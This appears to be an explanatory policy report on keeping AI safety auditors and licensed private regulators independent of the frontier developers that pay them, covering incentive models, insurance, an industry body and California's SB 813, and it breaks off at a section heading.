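# Keeping AI safety regulators and auditors independent of the companies they judge, and opening their methods to public comment

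## How commercial pressure reaches the bodies that judge AI safety

In an independent AI safety assessment, an outside body checks an AI system or the company behind it. These assessments mainly concern frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Frontier developers have mostly tested their own models and brought in outsiders when they chose to, but legislators have started to ask for more. A law Illinois passed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo an outside audit every year from 2028, by auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent" of them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys such laws and lists no authority that would decide which auditors meet that description.

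Most of the bodies that could judge AI safety are private, and the developer usually chooses and pays them. As in accounting and credit rating, this client-pays model gives an assessor that wants to keep a client a reason to tell the client what it hopes to hear.

### Who does what

The developer builds the model and holds nearly all the evidence about it, from training records to internal incident reports. The assessor is the outside body that tests, audits or certifies, and may be a nonprofit, a consulting firm or a government institute. A standard-setter writes the criteria or methods that assessors use, as the International Organization for Standardization does in many industries. Government can decide who may act as an assessor, and several recent laws and bills call a private assessor that a government has licensed or designated an independent verification organisation (IVO). Kalkar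 and colleagues argue that the body granting this status should not carry out evaluations itself, to avoid a conflict of interest.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that private bodies should do the auditing and public ones should supervise it. They say that public agencies struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts, and that private auditors stop any single institution from controlling all oversight. But private auditors need an income, and most threats to their independence come from that need. Assessors also often judge a developer partly against safety policies that the developer wrote, because no detailed and generally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI exist yet.

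Three kinds of judgement go by similar names. An evaluation measures something about a model, such as how much it could help a hacker. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have run such tests before release and found problems that developers then fixed. An audit examines a company's records, practices and claims against a standard. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did something close to an audit when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, assessing the company's argument about the danger of its models automating research. A certification is a verdict that a product meets set requirements. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that under the EU's AI Act, member states designate "notified bodies" to check certain high-risk systems before those systems go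 on the market.

Commercial pressure affects evaluations, audits and certificates differently. A developer can improve the results of an evaluation by choosing which tests to allow, and those of an audit by choosing which records to show. For a certificate, it needs the assessor's approval, often before a launch date. Certificates also go out of date quickly because developers keep changing their models. Kalkar and colleagues propose tying each finding to one version in one setting, and Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate lapse or drop in grade when the system changes materially.

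### The channels of pressure

In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic made the choice itself, and a company that chooses its assessor can switch next time to whichever one it expects to be most lenient, a practice called assessor shopping. This possibility puts pressure on an assessor that knows it has rivals, even if none of them has made an offer.

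Commercial pressure also reaches assessors through fees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, while conceding that pooled or government money would be better and that neither yet exists. How much a fee matters depends on the assessor's other income. In other fields, a client typically counts as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15% of an audit firm's yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI assessors could stay below that threshold, because there are so few frontier developers. An assessor with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each. A firm of Accenture's size could stay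 below the threshold more easily. Even so, Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading on news of the partnership, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026).

An assessor may also have other business with the company it judges. Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and under an earlier alliance the two companies agreed to jointly invest in a centre inside Accenture that designs new products around Claude. A harsh report on Claude would therefore hurt something Accenture sells. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid IVOs to sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, but the rule as worded would not cover an evaluator that builds its own products on the developer's model.

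Individual experts may also have a financial stake in the companies they judge. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own equity in frontier developers, and former employees of a company that is still private cannot easily sell their shares. Nonprofits can reduce their reliance on fees by raising donations. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, enough to make a nonprofit of its size far less dependent on any client. But donors can own shares in developers too, and they can stop giving, so a charity's independence depends on who its donors are.

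People move between AI developers and the bodies that evaluate them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised evaluation bodies probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI at the end of 2025, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Kalkar and colleagues describe a pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff. An evaluator who hopes to work at a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and one who recently left may still share its view of which risks are serious.

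Developers can also put pressure on evaluators by controlling access to their models. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who can use their models and in what form, and researchers who probe too hard risk losing access. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers could not fully evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because the model refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model. These limits were a safeguard, not a punishment, but a developer that can lift them for some testers can do so as a favour. Developers can also control what evaluators publish. Anthropic gave METR's team employee-like access in October 2026, and METR will publish what it finds, but Anthropic kept the authority to require redaction of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*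 (2026).

A company that can shape the standard by lobbying does not need to influence the assessor. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress. Under the bill, government would act only if an evaluation found "imminent catastrophic risk" from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model, with the threshold set at 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. They object that the most common harms of AI fall far below this. The threshold may be a defensible priority, but it comes from a company that it would bind, and even an honest assessor would have to let any lesser risk pass. Capture is the usual term for a regulator or standard-setter coming to serve the industry it oversees in this way.

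These examples show how commercial pressure could reach assessors, but none shows an assessor softening a finding. The better evidence that assessors do so comes from older industries, which have longer records.

### When honesty pays

Take an assessor that has found a serious fault in a client's model and can either report it or play it down. If it plays the fault down, there is a chance *p* that someone catches it, and a loss *L* if they do: fines, other clients, perhaps its licence. If it reports the fault, there is an added chance *q* that the client leaves, taking with it future fees worth *F*. The assessor gains from honesty when

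*p* × *L* > *q* × *F*

In this example with invented numbers, the client's future fees are worth $10 million. The client has a 50% chance of leaving after an honest report and a 10% chance after a lenient one, so *q*, the difference, is 40%, and honesty costs the assessor $4 million on average. Leniency has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the assessor $20 million, so it costs $1 million on average. The assessor is therefore $3 million better off on average by being lenient.

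A low *p* is realistic for AI because catastrophes are rare and much of the evidence stays confidential. A dangerous model might run for years without an accident that would reveal its safety report was too lenient.

Each defence changes one of the four terms or removes a further reward that would otherwise be added to the right-hand side. The table shows the defences applied one at a time to the same invented case.

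| Defence | What it changes | Result in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on contingent fees, meaning pay that depends on the result | An extra reward for leniency | A $1 million bonus for a pass would raise the cost of honesty to $5 million. The ban brings it back to $4 million. Leniency still pays. |
| Ban on selling other services | *F* | Consulting work worth $20 million would raise the cost of honesty to $12 million. The ban brings it back to $4 million. Leniency still pays. |
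| Levy funding, a compulsory charge on the whole industry | *F* | If the client now controls only $1 million of the assessor's future income, honesty costs $0.4 million. Honesty pays. |
| Assignment of the assessor by a third party | *q* | *q* falls to 5% and honesty costs $0.5 million. Honesty pays. |
| Re-checks of finished assessments | *p* | *p* rises to 25% and leniency costs $5 million. Honesty pays. |
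| Loss of licence | *L* | *L* rises to $60 million and leniency costs $3 million. Leniency still pays. |
| Ban on shareholdings | An individual's extra reward for leniency | An assessor whose own shares would drop by $100,000 after a bad report no longer has that loss to fear. |
| Cooling-off period, a required gap before a person may change sides | The value of a future job to an individual | If honesty cuts the chance of a $1 million job by 20 points, it costs that person $200,000. A gap that halves the job's value halves the cost. |

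Readers who substitute their own numbers may reach different verdicts, but each defence will still act on the same term of the formula. Bans on contingent fees are the easiest defence to agree on, and AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluators, already includes one. Brundage and colleagues consider such a ban important but insufficient, because an assessor may still believe that its next contract or continued access depends on a favourable finding. In the formula, the ban does not change *q* × *F*.

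If every developer pays a levy into a fund but still picks the assessor who receives its share, it controls who gets paid, and *F* hardly changes. Kalkar and colleagues therefore combine the levy with assignment. Developers would pay mandatory fees to a fund administrator, which would select, assign and pay the IVOs, and neither developers nor IVOs would have a say in running the fund. Brundage and colleagues find the evidence on alternative payment models thin and recommend none, though they see promise in payment by insurers, who lose money when they misjudge a risk. They wanted progress by the end of 2026, but Anthropic's deal with Accenture in September still used direct payment. An experiment outside AI, which changed how pollution auditors in Gujarat were assigned and paid, offers some evidence that combining a levy with assignment works.

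Re-checks and the loss of a licence multiply each other's effect. In the invented case, neither *p* at 10% nor *L* at $60 million is enough alone, but together they make leniency cost $6 million on average, so the assessor does better by being honest. A harsh penalty deters little if almost nobody expects to suffer it, and a government with only a handful of competent assessors may hesitate to strike one off. Kalkar and colleagues propose re-checking a mix of high-stakes evaluations, cases that drew credible complaints and cases picked at random. The random checks probably matter most, because a lenient report that pleases the client may never draw a complaint. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access.

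The shortage of experts limits defences aimed at individuals. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which is easy to apply. A long cooling-off period is harder, and Brundage and colleagues would let a developer's recent employees work on narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor without such ties. Rotating assessors would shrink *F*, because an assessor whose term is about to end has few future fees to protect, but each newcomer must learn the developer's systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) weighs these drawbacks and predicts that disclosing and managing conflicts will be especially important in such a small field. Disclosure doesn't directly change any of the four terms, and it helps only if somebody reads the disclosures and acts on them.

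The formula also assumes that assessors know when they are being lenient. Kalkar and colleagues point out that bias can unconsciously affect which evidence experts notice, and penalties cannot deter mistakes that assessors don't know they are making. Assignment and levy funding work better here than penalties because they remove the reason to favour the client.

### What public comment can add

None of these defences fixes a weak standard. Public comment is meant to do that. A body publishes a draft, invites criticism and revises the draft. Outsiders may find errors, such as a test that is meant to measure whether a model could help build a weapon but actually measures recall of textbook facts. They may also spot a favour to industry. A developer's request in a private meeting leaves no public record, but anyone can compare written comments with the final text and see who got what they asked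 for.

Public comment can also bring in value judgements that technical staff have no special authority to make. No experiment can settle whether government should step in at 50 deaths or at five. Kalkar and colleagues hold that IVOs should not decide on their own which risks warrant intervention, and that value choices in an evaluation should be explicit. But developers have the most staff to write comments and know their own models best, so their submissions may well be both the most useful and the most self-interested.

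Public comment on a government's rules for assessors may not extend to the assessors' own methods. The rules cover who may hold a licence, which conflicts disqualify them, who pays and what they must publish. A US agency normally makes such rules by notice and comment, which means it publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and answers the significant ones before making the rule final. An assessor's methodology consists of the tests, metrics, thresholds and procedures it uses to reach a judgement. A private body has no general duty to consult anyone about its methodology unless a law or its licence imposes one, so each assessor could set its pass mark in private even after an agency has spent a year consulting on conflicts of interest.

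A developer that has seen the test questions can train its model to pass them, so opening a methodology to comment carries a risk that opening the rules does not. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors must keep some of their methods private. An assessor could still publish what it measures, how it scores the answers and where it sets the threshold, and withhold only the questions. The public could not then check the questions for errors, so a supervisor or a second assessor with confidential access would have to do so.

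## Licensed private regulators: the regulatory markets proposal

Under the regulatory markets proposal, government would decide what results AI companies must achieve, then license and supervise private firms that work out how to achieve them. Each covered company would have to buy oversight from one of these firms. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who has worked at two frontier developers, first released the proposal in December 2019 and have revised it since.

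Clark and Hadfield both had ties to companies that their scheme would regulate. When they set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), Clark worked at OpenAI, and Hadfield listed OpenAI as one of four affiliations. In *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), Clark's employer is Anthropic, which he co-founded, and Hadfield still lists OpenAI. By the time the journal version appeared under the same title in winter 2026 (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), Hadfield was at Johns Hopkins University and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, and Clark was still at Anthropic. These ties are a reason to examine closely what the design leaves to the developer, above all the choice of who judges it. They do not make the design wrong, and it would bind Anthropic more tightly than a voluntary deal like the one with Accenture does.

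### Two deficits

Hadfield and Clark argue that current AI regulation has a technical deficit, meaning that legislatures and agencies cannot turn broad aims such as "safe" or "unbiased" into technical requirements, or at least not fast enough. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, attributes the problem to companies holding the knowledge that regulators need. A regulator can buy a car and crash it to test its safety, but someone testing a chatbot from outside the company can send it prompts without seeing how often real users send similar ones or which hidden filters shape the replies.

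Governments have mostly left the details to industry standard-setters, which creates what Hadfield and Clark call a democratic deficit. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes its standards in committees of experts, most of whom work for the companies that will use them. Under its main standard for managing AI, a business adopts objectives such as fairness and then checks itself against them, so the business makes the hard choices itself. The public also can't easily get access to these standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of them, under a licence that forbade sharing.

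Hadfield and Clark do not think more open committees would solve this. When the private Franklin Institute wrote safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, everyone already agreed that riverboats should not explode, so the standards could be left to engineers. People do not agree on how much risk to accept from AI in exchange for its benefits, and Hadfield and Clark want bodies that answer to voters to decide.

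### How the market would work

The proposal's worked example is the risk that somebody uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government first announces when it expects to license private regulators and when every frontier developer must have a paid contract with one. It then appoints a group of experts to grant the licences. The experts start with a general principle rather than a list of approved tests. They ask whether an applicant's methods give high confidence that skilled attackers could not get a model to help them produce certain toxins, and they decide what counts as high confidence. Over time they add more specific requirements or numerical thresholds.

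A licensed firm turns the government's aim into tests, applies them to its clients' models and charges for the work. In this example the work is red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave. Private regulators would both set standards and assess models against them. They could also impose fines, so they would have more power than an ordinary auditor. The expert group keeps re-examining their methods and results, and it can suspend or revoke a licence or attach conditions to it.

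Developers may pick any licensed firm and may switch. Hadfield and Clark want the firms to compete on cost and efficiency. They do not expect the firms to compete on how well they protect the public, because every firm must meet the government's standard to keep its licence. The market's main purpose is to attract investment in tools for overseeing AI. Companies spend billions on making AI more capable, and Hadfield and Clark doubt that public agencies could ever fund or build equally sophisticated oversight tools.

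A private regulator could hold licences from several countries. If one country accepted regulators that audit training data and another insisted on tests of the finished system, a developer could choose a regulator that both recognise. Governments would then not need to agree on a single standard.

In this design, the public influences the required outcomes through ordinary government rulemaking. The licensing agency oversees the private regulators' methods and would have to catch a bad test itself.

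### Capture and assessor shopping

Private regulators sell their services to the companies they oversee. Clark and Hadfield's 2020 paper warns of the main danger in this arrangement, that the two may collaborate to "cheat on government goals", and the 2026 version repeats the warning. Their main safeguard is a government that checks results and can credibly take licences away. They also expect rival firms to expose each other's cheating, and they point out that government would have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 companies. That last advantage mostly disappears for frontier AI, where there may be only a dozen developers to watch.

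The 2020 paper tests the idea against examples from older industries. Its main warning comes from the credit rating agencies, which kept their official status despite repeated failures. Another comes from the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after the US aviation regulator had let Boeing's own staff do much of the certification work. A 2015 government inquiry had found that one inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work and had reviewed nine of them in a year.

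Clark and Hadfield were more hopeful about medical devices. Five countries accept a single audit by an approved private firm, and officials sit in on some audits to check the auditors. The number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. Growth is weak evidence of quality, though, and Clark and Hadfield concede that it was too early to judge the results.

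Clark and Hadfield also cite England and Wales, where a government board has approved competing regulators of lawyers since 2007, nine of them by 2020. Lawyers rarely switch regulators, because each one is tied to a professional title that takes years to earn. Clark and Hadfield count this as a flaw, since regulators that cannot lose clients have little reason to innovate. But it also protects a strict regulator from losing lawyers to a more lenient one. The market they recommend, where switching is easy, would lack that protection.

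Hadfield's reply is that a private regulator's market share "drops to zero" if government finds that it has failed. In the formula from the previous section, easy switching keeps *q* high, and the design relies on a very large *L* to outweigh it. How large *L* is depends on how many clients the firm has. Suppose it has *n* clients, each worth the same future fees *F*, and would lose them all if caught. Then *L* = *n* × *F*, and honesty pays when

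*p* > *q* / *n*

With *q* at 40%, as in the earlier example, a private regulator with five clients stays honest if the chance of exposure is above 8%. One with two clients needs a chance above 20%, and one with a single client needs 40%. If a dozen developers were spread evenly over six private regulators, each regulator would have two clients. More competition therefore weakens the threat meant to keep regulators honest, and the caps on market share that Hadfield and Clark suggest would weaken it too. They acknowledge that two or three developers could not support a competitive market, but independence is already a problem with a dozen.

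The calculation also assumes that government would be willing to revoke a licence. Clark and Hadfield draw this lesson from the rating agencies, which were hard to remove because so many financial rules relied on them. The 2026 version adds that regulatory markets cannot make up for a lack of political will.

### Paying regulators to stay strict

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how government might reward private regulators. In the model, AI companies choose between safe and unsafe behaviour, and respond to how likely their regulator is to catch them. Private regulators vary in how well they detect unsafe behaviour, and government chooses what to pay them for. A "bounty incentive" pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant incentive" pays a regulator unless it fails to detect unsafe behaviour.

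Bova and colleagues find that paying regulators bounties for catching unsafe behaviour destabilises the market. Good regulators can go out of business because they deter the behaviour they are paid to catch. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose strict checking costs a regulator an extra $2 million, and companies behave safely under a strict regulator and unsafely under a lax one. The lax regulator still catches 20% of unsafe behaviour by luck. With a bounty of $10 million, the strict regulator has nothing to catch and loses $2 million, while the lax one earns $2 million on average.

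Now suppose that government pays the $10 million by default and withholds it for a miss. The strict regulator keeps $8 million after costs. The lax one misses 80% of unsafe behaviour, so if government discovers every miss it earns only $2 million on average. Strictness pays, but only because government finds the misses. If it discovers each one with probability *m*, strictness pays when

*V* × (1 − *d*) × *m* > *c*

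where *V* is the payment, *d* is the lax regulator's chance of catching unsafe behaviour anyway, and *c* is the extra cost of being strict. With these numbers *m* must be above 25%. At 10% the lax regulator would earn $9.2 million and beat the strict one.

A bigger payment would lower the threshold, but Bova and colleagues advise against generous incentives, which can lead to overregulation, except where an accident would do great harm to outsiders. That exception arguably covers the catastrophic risks of frontier AI. They also consider detection quality a crucial measure of a market's health and conclude that a regulatory market still needs a vigilant government regulator to assess its effects. Their model supports regulatory markets on a condition that Hadfield and Clark's basic design does not meet, because in that design the private regulator's main income is the developer's fee, and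 no fee depends on what the regulator missed.

### Private governance and the IVO model

Hadfield and Clark would require developers to buy oversight, whereas *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would offer them legal protection for choosing it. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, and later worked in the White House science office. Under his plan, a developer that opts in must meet a private body's published standards and pass a yearly audit. In exchange, it can't be sued in tort, the branch of law that covers compensation for harm, over other people's misuse of its models. The protection lapses if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it never covers harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as harm caused by a model that escapes during testing.

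A government commission would license the private bodies and audit them periodically, but it would have no broad power to write rules. Ball wants it to judge applicants narrowly on technical ability. The private bodies would therefore decide what counts as safe enough, a choice that Hadfield and Clark would give to government.

Ball's safeguard against assessor shopping is to penalise all the companies a private body oversees when it fails. If companies A and B both choose the most lenient body and B's poorly supervised model then causes a disaster, government can revoke the body's licence, and both companies lose their legal protection. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a body known to be lax. To address the problem of staff who come from industry, Ball suggests making them sell their shares, barring recent industry employees from the bodies' boards and capping the proportion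 of staff with an industry background.

Unlike the original design, collective punishment changes the developer's incentives as well as the assessor's. But it may be too harsh to use. Revoking a licence would expose careful companies to lawsuits because of a careless one, and a commission might hesitate to do that to half the industry. Ball calls it a blunt instrument and wants it kept for serious misconduct, so ordinary leniency would probably go unpunished. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, adds that Ball wants niche bodies with few members, where peer pressure would be weak.

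A developer that dislikes a strict assessor can switch to a more lenient one or, if the scheme is voluntary, leave it altogether and face ordinary liability. This limits how strict private bodies can be, because developers will leave if complying is a greater burden than the legal protection is worth. Ball sees the option to leave as a strength, because it tests the scheme against the existing system. A voluntary scheme suits everyday harms better than catastrophes, because a developer that might go bankrupt before paying most of the damages from a catastrophe has less to gain from protection.

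Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* returns to having government set the outcomes but keeps participation voluntary. Developers who take part might gain customers, insurance cover or protection in court. The legal protection would be weaker than under Ball's proposal. According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*, a certified company would be presumed to have met a heightened standard of care, but the presumption would be rebuttable, so an injured person could still win by proving otherwise. A failed California bill and a pilot enacted in Connecticut both draw on the IVO idea.

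Fathom, which says it takes no money from corporations, including frontier developers, argues that competition between IVOs produces a race to the top. That would require customers who want strict assessment and can recognise it. Participants in Fathom's own workshop in February 2026 reported that industry demand was still too weak and that investors were hesitant.

Fathom has also become more critical of letting developers hire their own assessors. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* ranks an OpenAI proposal as the weakest of three because developers would hire their own auditors without the financial-independence rules that a government licence could impose. The piece leaves open whether there should be one IVO or a competitive market. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, pairs voluntary verification for everyday harms with compulsory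 verification for catastrophic ones, as a bill now in Congress would require.

### Insurers as referees

A licensed regulator still has a conflict of interest if the companies it judges choose and pay it. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this the central objection to IVOs and proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. Developers would have to buy cover for the harm they might cause, and insurers would assess the risk. An insurer that was too lenient would charge too little and have to pay claims from its own capital, whereas a lenient IVO would collect its fee without bearing that loss.

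Insurers can reduce a risk as well as price it. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, point to the fire insurance society that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which improved firefighting equipment and encouraged people to build in brick. Another LawAI piece, whose author works for an AI insurance company, explains why insurers do this. Lower risks allow lower premiums, which win customers, and once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps whatever it saves by preventing accidents. This is why car insurers use safety training and devices that track driving.

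Assessor shopping is also possible with insurance, since developers would presumably choose their insurer and could look for the one with the fewest conditions. But an insurer that ignores a danger to win a customer also takes on the financial risk of that danger.

Insurers know little about the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. LawAI blames poor data, because most firms that suffered attacks kept quiet to protect their reputations. An insurer of frontier AI would have even less data, with no past catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. A Fortune opinion piece (2026) argues that outsiders have no independent way to tell a developer with excellent safety practices from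 a mediocre one. Insurers would need to tell them apart before they could offer the better developer a lower premium.

CSIS therefore recommends licensed IVOs alongside a federal backstop for insurers. It would matter a great deal who hires the IVO, because an insurer that commissions an assessment wants to know about faults before it sets a price, while a developer looking for cheap cover would prefer that the IVO miss them.

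Insurers' capital is also limited. Thomas notes that the pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft, and that government provides another tier above it. An insurer with a $500 million limit would pay the same for a $50 billion loss as for a $500 million one, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between them. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests using catastrophe bonds to draw on a larger pool of money. Investors put up money in advance, receive regular payments and lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Regulators could make such bonds a condition of a developer's licence.

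Trout (2024) proposes that government insure the developers of large models directly and charge each a compulsory fee based on its risk. This covers bigger disasters, but it puts taxpayers' money at stake, and officials who set the fee too low lose none of their own. Trout concedes that the argument based on government's own costs fails for existential risks, because no government could pay for them afterwards.

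Liability insurance also pays out only when the insured company is legally liable. If Ball's legal protection applied, an insurer would owe nothing for most harm caused by misuse, so it would have little reason to prevent that harm. A legislature that adopted both ideas would therefore not get the full benefits of both.

### An industry body under government supervision

Thomas, a law student at Harvard, would drop competition between assessors. Thomas's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that every US stockbroking firm must join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The industry funds its $1.3 billion budget. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and requires a majority of its directors to be independent.

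For AI, Congress would require large developers to join the body and would create a new agency to supervise it. Thomas would build the body out of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that most leading developers already belong to. Every member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Companies would lend safety staff to the committees that write the audit rules. The body could do the audits itself or use outside firms. If a model scored too high on a test of biological risk, the body could demand further tests, and it could suspend the model if the developer released it anyway.

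Under compulsory membership, no developer can threaten to leave for an easier assessor or withhold its fees, so both *q* and *F* in the earlier formula are close to zero. Thomas also argues that developers could agree on safety rules without breaking competition law, and that none would lose business by being careful because rivals would face the same requirements.

This design gives public comment a firmer role than the others do. Major rule changes would go through public comment and agency review before taking effect. Minor changes, including updated tests, could take effect immediately, though the agency could reverse them. At FINRA the public has 60 days to comment on such changes. Thomas contends that this would replace quiet lobbying with a formal process on the record. The fast track would also let a weak test take effect before any outsider had seen it, even though changing a benchmark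 can matter as much as changing a rule.

The obvious objection is that the members could capture the body, since they would pay for it, help govern it and supply some of its experts. Thomas admits the risk and says every scheme faces it. FINRA's history gives some support to both sides, because the system corrected itself, but only after the damage was done. The SEC required more diverse boards, with seats for the public, after a 1994 scandal, and FINRA set up a whistleblower office after the Bernie Madoff fraud. FINRA also has more than 3,000 members, while an AI body might have a dozen, each rich and politically powerful. The agency and the public could watch a small group more easily, but its members could also agree more easily on rules that suit them all.

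Thomas makes a strong argument against regulatory markets. Government would have to run its own tests to know whether a private regulator's verdicts are right, which would duplicate the regulator's work. Hadfield replies that officials can judge results without knowing the best way to achieve them. That is true for self-driving cars, where accidents are common enough to count, but not for biological weapons, because five years without an attack could be due to luck rather than good regulation.

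### Who loses money when the assessor is lenient?

| Design | Who pays the assessor | Who loses money after a lenient verdict | What triggers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | The developer, which must choose one | The private regulator, up to its whole business | Government finds the failure and revokes the licence |
| Ball's private governance | The developer, if it opts in | The private body and every developer it certified; also people harmed by misuse, who usually cannot sue | For the companies, revocation; for victims, the harm itself |
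| Fathom's IVO model | The developer, if it opts in | The IVO, and the developer if a court rejects its defence | Revocation or a lawsuit |
| Mandatory insurance | The developer, through its premium | The insurer up to its limit, then the developer, victims or taxpayers | A successful claim |
| Supervised industry body | All developers, through compulsory fees | Nobody automatically | The supervising agency steps in |

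Insurance gives the most direct answer, because the insurer bears the loss without an official having to decide that the assessment was bad. It works best for harms that are frequent enough to price and small enough to pay for. The industry body gives the weakest answer. Rival companies would object if it favoured one of them, but they would have no such reason to object to rules that were too easy for everyone.

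R Street, a free-market think tank, would rely on reputation instead of licences. It expects lax providers of AI oversight to lose credibility and customers, and names credit rating agencies among its examples of private governance. Clark and Hadfield use the same agencies as a warning, and cite evidence that one responded to reputational damage by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

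Every entry in the table comes too late for the worst disasters. An insurer can pay out only the money it has, and the most a private regulator can lose is its business. Re-checks could still deter leniency by exposing it before any harm occurs. Hadfield and Clark accept that government would need its own technical experts and a robust budget for this kind of oversight. Under their proposal, developers' fees would cover some of the cost of regulation, but funding for checking the private regulators would still depend largely on politicians.

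## California's law on AI verifiers, with Connecticut's pilot and New York's bills

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, a law under which the state will designate private assessors of AI risk as IVOs. The official record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August 2026 and the Senate approved it by 37 to 0 the same day. An earlier version stalled in a Senate committee in May 2025, and some commentary from August 2026 describes the bill as having failed.

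State senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, rewrote it several times. The bill began in February 2025 as a proposal on how long occupational therapists should keep patients' records, and became a bill about AI a month later. The AI versions differ in who would approve the assessors, what developers would gain by using them and how much influence outsiders would have over the rules.

| Version | Who approves assessors | What a developer gains in court | Independence rules | Outside input |
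|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | A full defence, except for intentional misconduct | Assessors audit their own independence | None required |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | A presumption of reasonable care, which an injured person can rebut | Attorney General must write conflict-of-interest rules | Stakeholders advise on those rules |
| January 2026 | State commission | Nothing | Commissioners may not own shares in AI companies; commission may write conflict rules for IVOs | Public registry of IVOs' standards; commission must "facilitate comment" |
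| July 2026 | State agency, using criteria from a commission that includes AI businesses | An audit counts as relevant evidence | Criteria must consider how IVOs manage conflicts | Working groups |
| Law of September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit counts as relevant evidence | No pay that depends on results; agency must consider operational and management dependence | Working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies |

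### Immunity for certified models

The first AI version called the assessors multistakeholder regulatory organisations (MROs). California's Attorney General would designate at least one, for three years at a time. Each MRO would write its own plan for judging AI systems, which the Attorney General could not alter, and would certify the systems that met its requirements. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer would have a defence in court unless its misconduct had been intentional.

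*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing that April, gives an example of what this would allow. A company buys a certified AI system for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety faults and puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable, and the bill's only penalty would be that the MRO could lose its designation. The committee also warned that MROs competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards, whereas Fathom expects competition to raise them.

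Fathom sponsored the bill, and the committee described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO". Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify. A coalition of three advocacy groups doubted that anyone except perhaps Fathom could meet the requirements. The Attorney General had to designate at least one MRO, and so would almost certainly have approved a sole qualified applicant. This does not prove that Fathom shaped the bill for its own benefit, but Fathom was promoting rules that it expected to work under. Although it takes no corporate money, an MRO could have earned fees from the developers it certified.

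McNerney agreed to several amendments, and the committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0. Under the amendments, certification would create only a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The Attorney General would also have to consult stakeholders and write conflict-of-interest rules covering MROs' boards, donors and income from certification. The bill then went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which examines costs, and stopped there on 23 May 2025.

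### The rise and fall of the commission

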